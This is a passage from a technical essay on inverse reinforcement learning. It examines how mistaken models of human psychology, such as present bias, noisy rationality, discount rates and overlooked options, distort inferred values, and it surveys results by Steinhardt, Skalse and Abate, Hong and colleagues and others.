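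In the terms used here, these are normative assumptions. Applied to the degenerate pairs, the Rationalization Principle alone excludes very little. The greedy pair satisfies it, because a person who wants to do exactly what she does is always serving her desires. Charity excludes the greedy pair, because nobody who had lived the commuter's life would come to want exit 12 for its own sake, with no interest in where the road leads. This exclusion depends on comparing her with ourselves, so it is only as reliable as the resemblance between her and us. If somebody has unusual tastes, a charitable interpreter will think they are making mistakes.

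In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis decided that his question about how to interpret Karl was too individualistic. It would be the right question if Karl were one of a kind, but there are others like him. The same idea is useful in value learning. An analyst can study how defaults affect hundreds of people before interpreting one person, though the analyst learns only the size of the effect this way.

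Many philosophers doubt that any set of principles would single out one interpretation of a person's behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces that doubt from W. V. Quine through Davidson, Lewis and Dennett. The employee who never leaves her pension plan's default shows how two reasonable principles can conflict. An interpreter who assumes her behaviour makes sense will suppose that opting out is a real nuisance and that she is right to avoid it. If he instead assumes she wants what he would want in her place, he will suppose that she wants a comfortable retirement and is failing to arrange one. Her contributions are the same in either case, so he has to decide which principle takes priority.

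## Testing by prediction, and why a good score is not enough

After using a chosen psychology to fit a value model, an analyst will probably check first whether the two together predict choices left out of the fitting. This check takes little effort and catches real faults, because if the pair predicts badly, at least one of the two must contain an error. A good score is harder to interpret, because it measures the pair together and the analyst wants to know only about the value model.

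### Right predictions from a wrong hidden quantity

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains how good predictions can coexist with wrong values. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses but nobody observes. Let $x$ be the situation, $y$ the choice, and $z$ the value a person places on her options. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ predicts her choice by summing over everything $z$ might be:

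$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p_\theta(y, z \mid x)$$

Fitting adjusts $\theta$ until the left-hand side matches the recorded choices. The values appear only inside the sum, so fitting never compares them with the true values. Enough data will still lead to the right $z$ if the model can represent the true process, given some technical conditions. This guarantee no longer holds when the model is misspecified, so $z$ may not be the utility function even if it is labeled that way.

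Steinhardt's example is a model of which drinks people buy. Customers like cold drinks on hot days, but the data don't include the temperature. If a discount coincided with a heatwave, the model may attribute the extra sales to the discount. Or it may push the estimated values of hot and cold drinks closer together and treat the remaining variation as noise. Either way, it can still predict sales well in the same shop while misdescribing what the customers want.

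This differs from overfitting, in which a model with too little data memorises noise. Steinhardt illustrates the difference with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the curve is $y = x^2$, the best line through points between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and the best line through points between −1 and 0 has a slope of −1. More points from the same ranges would not change either slope, and each line would predict held-out points from its own range about as well as it fitted the original ones. Yet one line implies that $y$ rises with $x$ and the other that it falls, and neither held-out test would reveal the conflict.

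### Alice's nine days, and a goal on day 100

In a follow-up essay, Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to IRL. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings a reward $R$, and finishing later is very slightly worse than finishing early. If Alice were fully rational, she would therefore work on the first day or not at all, but she waits until the last possible day.

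Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two models, one day at a time. One assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. After six days of delay, the first model assigned a very high probability to $R$ being below 1, meaning that Alice did not care enough about the paper to write it. The second never assigned this a high probability. When Alice did the work, the first model's estimate of $R$ jumped back to roughly its starting point, because it could fit the whole sequence only by treating her behaviour as very noisy. The nine days of choices therefore gave it almost no information about how much she cared.

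Alice's delay does not prove that she is a procrastinator or that the second model is right. Economists commonly describe present bias with a number $\beta$, which multiplies the weight of everything in the future. At 0.7, a benefit counts for 30% less if it isn't immediate. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann formula.) Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person with no such bias who finds working more burdensome on some days than on others. She may sensibly wait for an easier day, and she has fewer chances left as the deadline approaches. In one of their examples, her pattern of completion is almost identical to that of somebody with a $\beta$ of 0.7 who faces different burdens.

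Their general result is stronger, and holds even if the analyst knows the exact probability of completion on every day. Suppose the costs come from the same distribution each day, and the person either foresees her bias perfectly or is entirely unaware of it. Then any pattern in which completion never becomes less likely as the deadline approaches is compatible with every value of $\beta$. This is a practical analogue of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with unobserved costs in place of the unknown reward function. An analyst who assumes a particular shape for the cost distribution can estimate $\beta$, but the estimate can be wrong if the shape is wrong. When Heidhues and Strack simulated an unbiased person and fitted the wrong shapes, their estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.561 to 0.819, and some of these wrong models fitted so closely that an analyst with ordinary data would struggle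 to notice the error.

In Steinhardt and Evans's other example, a person spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys dull work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if it makes even two small errors about her routine, it scores 98%, lower than the absurd model.

A better scoring rule would not necessarily fix this. The usual candidate, the log score, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened, and so punishes confident mistakes. Suppose the "enjoys dull work" model gives dull work a 99% chance every day. Its total over the hundred days is about −5.6, most of which comes from the last day. The model with the goal does better only if it gives the right action a probability above about 94.6% on a typical day, which is demanding for a model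 of a human being. Steinhardt and Evans add a warning from the history of linguistics. Linguists had good reasons to think that sentences are built as trees, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated them essentially as strings of words.

### What changed situations can settle

Steinhardt proposes judging an estimate of a hidden quantity by whether it gives accurate predictions in many situations that might have arisen, not just in the one that supplied the data. The straight line fails this test as soon as $x$ leaves its range. The "enjoys dull work" model fails when someone offers the worker a shortcut to her goal, because it predicts that she will decline and carry on.

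The proposal also separates the two readings of the person who keeps the default option A 73% of the time. Either she has no bias, or she prefers B by 0.5 and defaults pull her by 1.5. The two readings disagree sharply once the default changes:

| Default option | Chance that she picks A, if she has no bias | Chance that she picks A, if defaults pull her |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 73% |
| Neither | 73% | 38% |
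| B | 73% | 12% |

A few dozen choices with B as the default would show which column is correct.

This demand is hard to meet, since analysts rarely get to see the situations that didn't arise. Steinhardt admits that he does not know how to train a model to do well in them. A statistician who commented on his essay doubted that thinking about such situations gets around misspecification at all, because a misspecified model can also make wrong predictions about them. That seems right, but the proposal can still be used to judge a finished model.

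Even unlimited experiments would leave a more serious gap. Steinhardt argues that any feature of a utility function that could lead to a particular action in some situation would have to match reality. This is true if the model's account of choice is correct, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an error in that account can cancel out an error in the utility function in every situation.

Steinhardt and Evans concede that a theory of someone's values can predict his behavior well and still be wrong. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment guaranteed to help him quit. Perhaps he is in denial about his health, or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behavior across a huge range of imaginary situations. People who know something about addiction may still doubt that theory, and would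 not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would miss a person's true values even with data from an infinite series of random situations.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Another commenter on Steinhardt's essay thought that a capable enough learner would avoid the problem. If straight lines did not fit the data, it would try other shapes until one did. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They had a neural network learn a person's way of planning from her behaviour, rather than assuming it in advance. Because they used simulated people, they knew the true values and could check directly whether a model that predicted behaviour accurately also inferred those values accurately.

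The simulated people, or demonstrators, moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, walls blocked some other squares, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally. Two overvalued immediate rewards, but only one of them knew this and planned detours around temptation. A fourth saw only a few steps ahead. The fifth was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and the sixth was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves according to the Boltzmann formula, making twelve in all.

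The network contained an approximate planning procedure with adjustable parts. Given a map and a set of rewards, it produced moves. Shah and colleagues could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until its moves matched the demonstrator's, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, which it used in one of these ways:

- With known rewards, the network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards it was given, then used that planner to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000.
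- With no known rewards but a rational start, the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusted planner and rewards to fit the real demonstrator, either jointly or by turns.
- With no known rewards and no rational start, it skipped the imitation and adjusted both from scratch.
- With an assumed psychology, it learned to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent and then inferred the rewards without adjusting the planner further.

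For comparison, Shah and colleagues also inferred rewards with a nearly exact planning calculation in place of the network. They scored each method on reward recovery and prediction. For reward recovery, they planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured the true reward this earned as a percentage of the best possible. For prediction, they moved the walls, kept the rewards, and counted how often the inferred planner and rewards predicted the demonstrator's next move. The table shows both scores. The average prediction scores are simple means across the twelve demonstrators.

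| Method | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator | Reward recovered, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, average of twelve | Reward recovered, average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, no rational start | 72.4% | 2.6% | 69.1% | 2.6% |
| Training by turns, no rational start | 63.0% | −4.2% | 61.0% | −3.9% |
| Joint training, rational start | 63.6% | 88.5% | 61.2% | 86.4% |
| Training by turns, rational start | 62.8% | 86.2% | 60.7% | 85.0% |
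| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
| Network, optimality assumed | 61.3% | 87.3% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Network, Boltzmann assumed | 59.8% | 73.9% | 59.4% | 79.7% |
| Near-exact planning, optimality assumed | 25.7% | 98.1% | 24.1% | 71.9% |

For the optimal demonstrator, the method that predicted best recovered almost none of the reward, while the one that predicted worst recovered nearly all of it. An analyst who chose among these methods by their predictions would have picked the top row for all twelve demonstrators. The walls had moved, so this was a mild version of Steinhardt's test in changed situations, and it would not have prevented that choice.

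Part of the contrast may come from how the moves were scored. Shah and colleagues warn that high accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good. For example, a demonstrator heading for a square three up and three across has many shortest routes. A network can learn which one she tends to take, but an exact planner with the correct destination gets no credit if it chooses another. Accepting any equally good move would be fairer, but identifying those moves requires the true rewards, which nobody has for a real person.

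Ties cannot explain the two rows for training by turns. These methods used the same kind of network and predicted almost equally well, at 61.0% and 60.7%. Yet one earned a negative true reward, because its plans led into penalties, while the other earned 85.0% of the reward. They differed only in whether the network had begun by imitating a rational agent. Similarly, the near-exact planner predicted 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's moves and recovered 98.1% of the reward. With the noisy version of that demonstrator, it predicted almost as many moves, 24.2%, but recovered only 8.7% of the reward.

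The recovery figure for joint training without a rational start is 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, despite the differences in their behaviour. This suggests that the numbers the network stored as rewards had little to do with what the demonstrators wanted, and that the planner predicted their behaviour by other means.

On average, learning the psychology recovered more of the reward than assuming the wrong one, whether the method was given some known rewards or started by assuming a rational demonstrator. But the network planned only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the near-exact planner with the network reduced the reward recovered by about 11 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit. They also assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in every grid, which they call a strong assumption, and they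 tested no real people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but it drops the planner and proposes to learn directly how to infer rewards from behaviour.

### Whether the pattern has lasted

Even with better networks, accurate prediction is not reliable evidence that a model has learned what produces the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet, the hidden quantity here. The forces it produced were inaccurate, and the law of gravity they implied did not resemble Newton's and changed with the data used. The experiment did not involve human values, but the correct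 forces are known, so the model's answers could be checked directly.

A similar dispute surrounds Centaur, a language model that an international team trained on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than specialised psychological models do. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to output the letter J every time. A model that followed this instruction would have stopped resembling the human participants, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised models did in all four experiments. It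 did better with the original instructions, so it was not ignoring them entirely, and Liu and Ding do not think their result discredits the general approach.

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, used simulated participants, whose decision rule he could set. They chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. In the version where only past payoffs guided their choices, a fine-tuned LLaMA language model predicted those choices better than a simple model of learning from rewards (average log loss 0.39 against 0.56, where lower is better). Xie then gave each model the payoff history of a different participant. This raised the loss under the true decision rule by 2.07, but LLaMA's by only 0.19. LLaMA had predicted well while depending far too little on the payoffs that drove the choices. The simple model's response to the swap was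 closer to that of the true rule.

In Xie's other task, where participants searched a map for high payoffs, LLaMA predicted better than the simple model and also responded more faithfully. So a model can predict accurately and also give a faithful account of the process, but these are separate achievements, and an analyst has to measure both.

Tests on real people are harder because nobody knows their true rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Assuming instead that their foresight is limited and varies with the situation raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 54.9% to 64.7% on the road and from 62.9% to 71.8% on the highway. But a network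 that copied people's actions without modelling rewards did better, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

The more realistic psychology hardly changed the inferred rewards. The two methods' rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway, close to the correlation between repeated runs of a single method. This is mildly reassuring about the assumption that Kim and colleagues relaxed. But the two methods share most of their other assumptions, so their agreement doesn't show that the rewards are right. A gain of nine or ten points in prediction isn't evidence that the values improved, either.

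### Choosing tests that can fail

To design a useful prediction test, the analyst first writes down the interpretations of the person that fit the existing record but would lead an assistant to act differently, then looks for situations where they predict different choices. In the default example, the analyst would make B the default or remove the default. In the hundred-day project, the analyst would offer the short-cut. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on predictions closely tied to the reward function. The analyst should report these separately, since averaging them with predictions for a hundred routine days will obscure the results.

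A tester should change the choices people face as well as the people. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) predicted how much guaranteed money people would accept in place of a gamble. Within a single group of participants, flexible machine learning methods slightly outperformed economic models. Across groups, the errors of a standard psychological model of risk were mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable, while those of one machine learning method ranged from 1.02 to 6.42 times. But when every group had faced the same gambles, the methods did about equally well. A test with new participants and the same gambles would therefore not have revealed the machine learning method's weakness.

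If several changes are possible, the analyst can rank them by how much they would reveal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that some features of a reward function, such as the value of a place nobody can reach, cannot be learned from a given environment, however long one watches. Its method picks the environment that would add most to what the data already show, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. Because the method assumes an optimal demonstrator with a known amount of noise, it helps identify the values under a given psychology but cannot test the psychology itself.

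Before running the tests on people, the analyst should try them on simulated people with known values and a deliberately wrong psychology, much as Xie recommends. If the tests pass a value model that he knows is wrong, he can't rely on them to catch an error he doesn't know about. He should also compare the value model with a model that contains no values, such as a network that copies past actions. It means little if the value model predicts worse than the network in familiar situations, as Kim and colleagues' results show. A worse score in new situations is more worrying, because a value model is meant to carry over to them.

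Failures differ in how much they reveal:

| Change | Failure | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| New days, same situation | Accuracy falls | The model memorised its data, or the person has changed |
| Swap or remove the default, or reword the options | Her choices shift and the predictions don't | The psychology leaves out an influence, and the values have probably absorbed it |
| Offer a short-cut to the supposed goal | She takes it, against the prediction | The model has mistaken a means for an end |
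| Change the payoffs or the instructions | Her choices shift and the predictions barely move | The model predicts from habit, and its values do little work |
| Offer an earlier deadline | She pays to have it | Neither patience nor present bias explains her, if her costs are steady |

The last row follows from a surprising result in Heidhues and Strack. If the burden of doing a task is drawn from the same distribution every day, even a person with a strong present bias never wants a shorter deadline. Students who set themselves early deadlines must therefore expect that distribution to change or have some other psychology. This kind of failure is especially informative because it rules out a whole family of explanations, while most failures only show that a number needs correcting.

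A different kind of measurement is sometimes more informative than another observed choice. Heidhues and Strack show that it helps to ask Alice each day what she would pay to be rid of the task. If she is waiting for a day when the task is less of a burden, the value of waiting must drop quickly as the deadline approaches. If she is present-biased, it drops more slowly. In their example, five days of answers revealed almost nothing about her bias, while twenty were enough to estimate it closely, provided the analyst already knew how she weighed one future day against another.

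The analyst can stop collecting predictions when the remaining readings predict the same behavior in every situation he could arrange. In the case of the person with the default, the analyst reaches that point as soon as he has measured how strongly the default pulls, because no prediction score can show whether the pull is a mistake.

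## Measuring how far a wrong psychology moves the values

When no further prediction can distinguish two accounts of a person's psychology and values, an analyst can still infer her values under each psychology and compare them. If an assistant would act the same way under both sets of values, the analyst can leave the psychological question open, but otherwise the analyst has to settle it. To find out which, the analyst needs a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

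### When two reward functions amount to the same thing

Subtracting one reward function from the other is a misleading way to measure how much they differ. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying every reward by a thousand creates a huge numerical difference without changing what the best action is. Two reward functions with tiny values can be almost equal and still rank every policy in opposite orders. Checking whether the two agree on a set of test cases is not much safer, because an assistant that pursues the learned reward will steer into situations unlike the test cases.

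Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are harmless. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these operations turns one into the other:

- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* pays the person for arriving somewhere and takes the payment back when she leaves. If she discounts by 0.9 per step, a payment of 9 for joining the motorway and a charge of 10 for leaving it one step later cancel exactly. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.
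- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action without changing the average. If a train is on time 80% of the time, a reward of 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late averages 8. So does a reward of 5 for arriving on time and 20 for arriving late.

The STARC distance (short for standardised reward comparison) ignores all of these. It first replaces each reward function $R$ with $c(R)$, the numerically smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it. It then divides by the length of $c(R)$ to remove the scale, and takes half of the remaining difference:

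$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Suppose the person with the default has a third option, C. She keeps the default, A, 67% of the time and picks B 24% and C 9% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ at 1, the values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. If the default adds a mistaken pull of 1.5 to A, the values are instead 0.5, 1 and 0. For a single repeated choice, $c(R)$ subtracts the average, which leaves the two sets of values as (1, 0, −1) and (0, 0.5, −0.5). Dividing each by its length, 1.41 and 0.71, gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0, 0.71, −0.71). These are 1.0 apart, and the STARC distance is half that, 0.5.

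A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in reverse. By the formula, reward functions at right angles are 0.71 apart and those at 60 degrees are 0.5 apart, although Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions. A distance of 0.5 is still large. In the example, an assistant that trusted the first set of values when the second was right would choose A and lose half of the gap between her best and worst options. With only two options, the distance is 0 or 1 unless she is indifferent, so in the original example it reflects only the reversed ranking.

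The distance also limits how much harm a mistaken reward function can do. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward function $R_1$. If an assistant moves from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance always means that some such move would be costly. An older measure called EPIC lacks both guarantees. It takes no account of how the world responds to actions, and it can therefore place two reward functions almost as far apart as possible when they differ only by redistribution. The price of STARC's guarantees is that the analyst has to specify the environment and the discount rate before he can compute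 the distance.

### What a psychological model can tolerate

Given such a distance, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines precisely when a wrong psychology is good enough. Let $f$ be the planner that the analyst assumes and $g$ the one that the person really has. Her true values $R^*$ produce the policy $g(R^*)$, and the analyst finds some $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)$ is that same policy. The assumed planner tolerates the real one up to $\epsilon$ if $R_h$ is always within $\epsilon$ of $R^*$. To exclude cases that meet this condition by accident, the definition also requires that the method be at least this accurate when its psychology is correct, and that the assumed planner be able to produce every policy that the real one can.

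For the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, they prove that $f$ tolerates $g$ up to $\epsilon$ if and only if

$$g(R)=f(t(R))$$

for some function $t$ that moves no reward function by more than $\epsilon$. A person's errors are tolerable, in other words, exactly when she behaves as the assumed psychology would with slightly different values.

The pull of the default has this form, since a Boltzmann chooser who valued A 1.5 more would make the same choices. Whether that counts as "slightly different" depends on how much she cares which option she gets. The pull moved her inferred values by 0.5 in the example, but it would move them by only 0.09 if the stakes were ten times higher, with A, B and C worth 5, 10 and 0 to her. But the definition covers every reward function the analyst considers possible. If he allows for people who barely care which option they get, he can't guarantee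 a small error under a pull of any fixed size, however small.

Villin and colleagues use the same idea in their method for choosing informative environments. They require only that some nearby reward function explains the demonstrator's behaviour, and no longer that she is exactly as assumed. The learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as she does.

The earlier paper by Skalse and Abate asks for exact agreement instead of a small distance, which makes the answers easier to read:

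| Assumed psychology | What must be true of her for the inferred values to have the right best policies | What must be true of her for them to rank every policy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | She is exactly as assumed | Nothing would be enough |
| Boltzmann rationality | In every situation, her most frequent actions are the best ones | She is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description known | She maximises causal entropy, with any weight on keeping her behaviour varied |

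The analyst infers values poorly from an optimal person because her choices reveal only her favourite option. He never learns how she ranks the rest, even if he is right about her psychology.

The Boltzmann row bears on a common test of value models, which is to refit the model with several values of $\beta$ and see whether the conclusions change. The theorem guarantees that they won't, whatever the person is like, provided each fit uses one $\beta$ throughout and reproduces her policy. Passing the test is therefore no evidence about the values.

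The condition for getting the best policies right is fairly weak. A person may be careful in one situation and careless in another, as long as she does the best thing more often than anything else. If A is the default and the pull is 1.5, the person in the example violates the condition, because she mostly takes A when B is better for her.

The violation would not show up as a poor fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

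### Nearly right about her patience or her beliefs

An analyst must also assume how steeply a person discounts the future and what she thinks her actions will lead to. Published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so he will rarely get the rate exactly right. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that any error in either assumption removes the guarantee that the best policies under the inferred values are also the best under her actual values. A year later they proved that a nearly correct assumption can still lead to values that are far from correct, although they had earlier presumed otherwise.

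For example, a woman who discounts by 0.90 per step can go straight to her office or stop at a café on the way. Adding a reward of 900 for reaching the café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later doesn't change her behaviour, because she counts the penalty as 900. An assistant that discounts by 0.91 counts it as 910, which makes the café worse by 10. With the signs reversed, so that she is penalised for arriving and rewarded for leaving, the café becomes better by 10. If her ordinary reasons for and against the café amount to one or two units, a change of 10 is enough to determine which option the assistant ranks higher.

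Two people whose values contain these opposite payments would therefore act identically, even though their values are almost exact opposites under the assistant's discount rate. So the analyst must give the same answer for both. If their values are nearly 1 apart, his answer must be off by nearly 0.5 or more for at least one of them. Bringing the two discount rates closer doesn't help, because larger payments restore the gap. The theorem shows that no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however small the mistake about the discount rate. It covers all three standard models and holds whether the values are compared using the assistant's discount rate, the analyst's, or another one.

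The same holds for mistaken assumptions about how the world responds. Under both ways of rewarding a train journey (10 for on time and 0 for late, or 5 for on time and 20 for late), a passenger who believes the train is on time 80% of the time values the journey at 8. If it is really on time half the time, the journey is worth 5 under the first reward function and 12.5 under the second, and we can't tell from her behaviour which one is hers. Skalse and Abate also describe a grid on which two reward functions are identical if moves sometimes slip diagonally and exact opposites if they don't.

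The remaining theorem concerns small changes in the policy, such as the error from estimating it with a limited sample. A psychological model withstands these changes only if very different values always produce noticeably different behaviour. No continuous model has this property. For example, someone who values A 0.02 more than B picks A 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for someone with the opposite preference. Excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because one with large numbers can consist almost entirely of a bonus that every option shares.

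These results concern guarantees, and the cases that break them are peculiar. One involves a person who attaches an enormous reward to entering a café and an almost equal penalty to leaving it, which few people do. In another, a preference of +0.02 is confused with one of −0.02. STARC counts this as a complete reversal because the distance ignores scale, but the person loses only 0.02. Skalse and Abate accept that this second kind of case is not very worrying by itself, and that limiting the reward functions under consideration might remove some of the others. For instance, if only one step in the environment can carry any reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best. It is difficult, though, to exclude the strange reward functions without excluding the person's real one. An analyst who says that his model of the person's psychology is close enough is relying on such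 a restriction and should state it.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. For any continuous range of actions and any set of observations, they construct a hypothetical person who is arbitrarily close to the assumed psychology in every situation and would be likely to produce those observations. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared error that the range of possible rewards allows, so it can be arbitrarily large if that range is unbounded.

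The construction is adversarial because it gives the person a strong, unexplained attraction to a tiny region around each action the analyst observes. Suppose she prefers actions near 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but greatly overvalues a tiny region next to 1. An analyst who sees only a single action from that region will conclude that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and that seems right, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the analyst observes.

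Their positive result describes the reward function with a set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ be the true setting and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one. Let $D$ be the divergence between the real person and the assumed model, a measure of how much worse the model predicts her actions than a perfect account would. Then on average

$$\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

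The constant $c$ comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less popular must not become popular again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never move them towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward function.

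Suppose the data are unlimited. The assumed model, set to the true values, predicts her actions worse than a perfect account by exactly $D$. The best-fitting setting can't do better than a perfect account, so the two settings differ in predictive loss by at most $D$. Log-concavity makes the loss rise by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from the best-fitting setting, so the squared distance between the true values and the best-fitting ones is at most $2D/c$. This version of the argument requires log-concavity only of the assumed model, which the analyst can examine, whereas Hong and colleagues require it of the real person.

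The divergence is harder to examine, because the theorem defines it at the *true* values. In the two-option example, suppose the default pulls her by 1.5. The unbiased Boltzmann model fits her 73% exactly, but at her true values it would have predicted 38%, which makes $D$ about 0.26. With $c$ at about 0.20 over this range, the theorem allows a squared error of up to 2.6. The model infers +1.0 when the true value is −0.5, so the actual squared error is 2.25. This is within the bound, but the model still gets the direction of her preference wrong. The analyst sees only the perfect fit, and he can't calculate $D$ without already knowing her true values.

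For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the mistake. If the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor, for example, the bound is proportional to the difference between the assumed factor and the real one. But the bound also grows quickly as people become more patient and their discount factors approach 1. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound is about 67, which guarantees almost nothing.

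Their experiments are more encouraging than that figure. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could take a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and the task was to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In each world, the error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the task was to infer the landing pad's position from players who misjudged their engines' power or were still learning the game.

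Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate them, then shifted the assumed psychology step by step from near-perfect play towards this model. The estimate of the landing pad's position improved as the psychology became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small error in the psychology caused a large error in the estimate. This is good evidence about a task in which the experimenters set the goal and only one number was unknown, but weaker evidence about people whose goals nobody assigned.

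Both pairs of theorems can be true because they concern different problems. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and ask about the worst case, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best and bound the average error. The café example needs two large payments that cancel, which a neural network can represent but a reward function with one adjustable number cannot. The experiments are therefore less reassuring when the reward function is more flexible.

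The two groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance between two reward functions can be tiny even when they rank everything in opposite orders, that more than one reward function usually fits the data, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues describe a simple maze in which it fails, because one move is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also concede that small errors in a reward function can lead to large losses in an unfamiliar environment, so their bound on error in the inferred reward function does not limit the loss when an assistant acts on it.

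According to Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper, values learned with a correct psychology may still not carry over to a different environment. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the values will carry over if the person is observed in sufficiently different environments, even if the data never fully determine her reward function.

### Options she never considered, and biases that inform

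An analyst who correctly models how someone chooses can still be wrong about which options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet beside it concludes that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

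They simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava, and gave the robot mistaken lists of the routes that each person could have taken. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot's best plan often stayed the same. The averages differed greatly:

| Who has the best route on their list | How the robot's list differs from the person's | Average loss | Largest loss |
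|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Each has routes that the other lacks | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Only the robot | The robot's has extra routes | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Only the robot | Each has routes that the other lacks | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The loss is relative to what the robot would have achieved with the correct list, so a mistake can help by chance. Freedman and colleagues prove that the gains and losses balance out if the person would choose the same route from either list and each list is equally likely to be the correct one while the robot uses the other.

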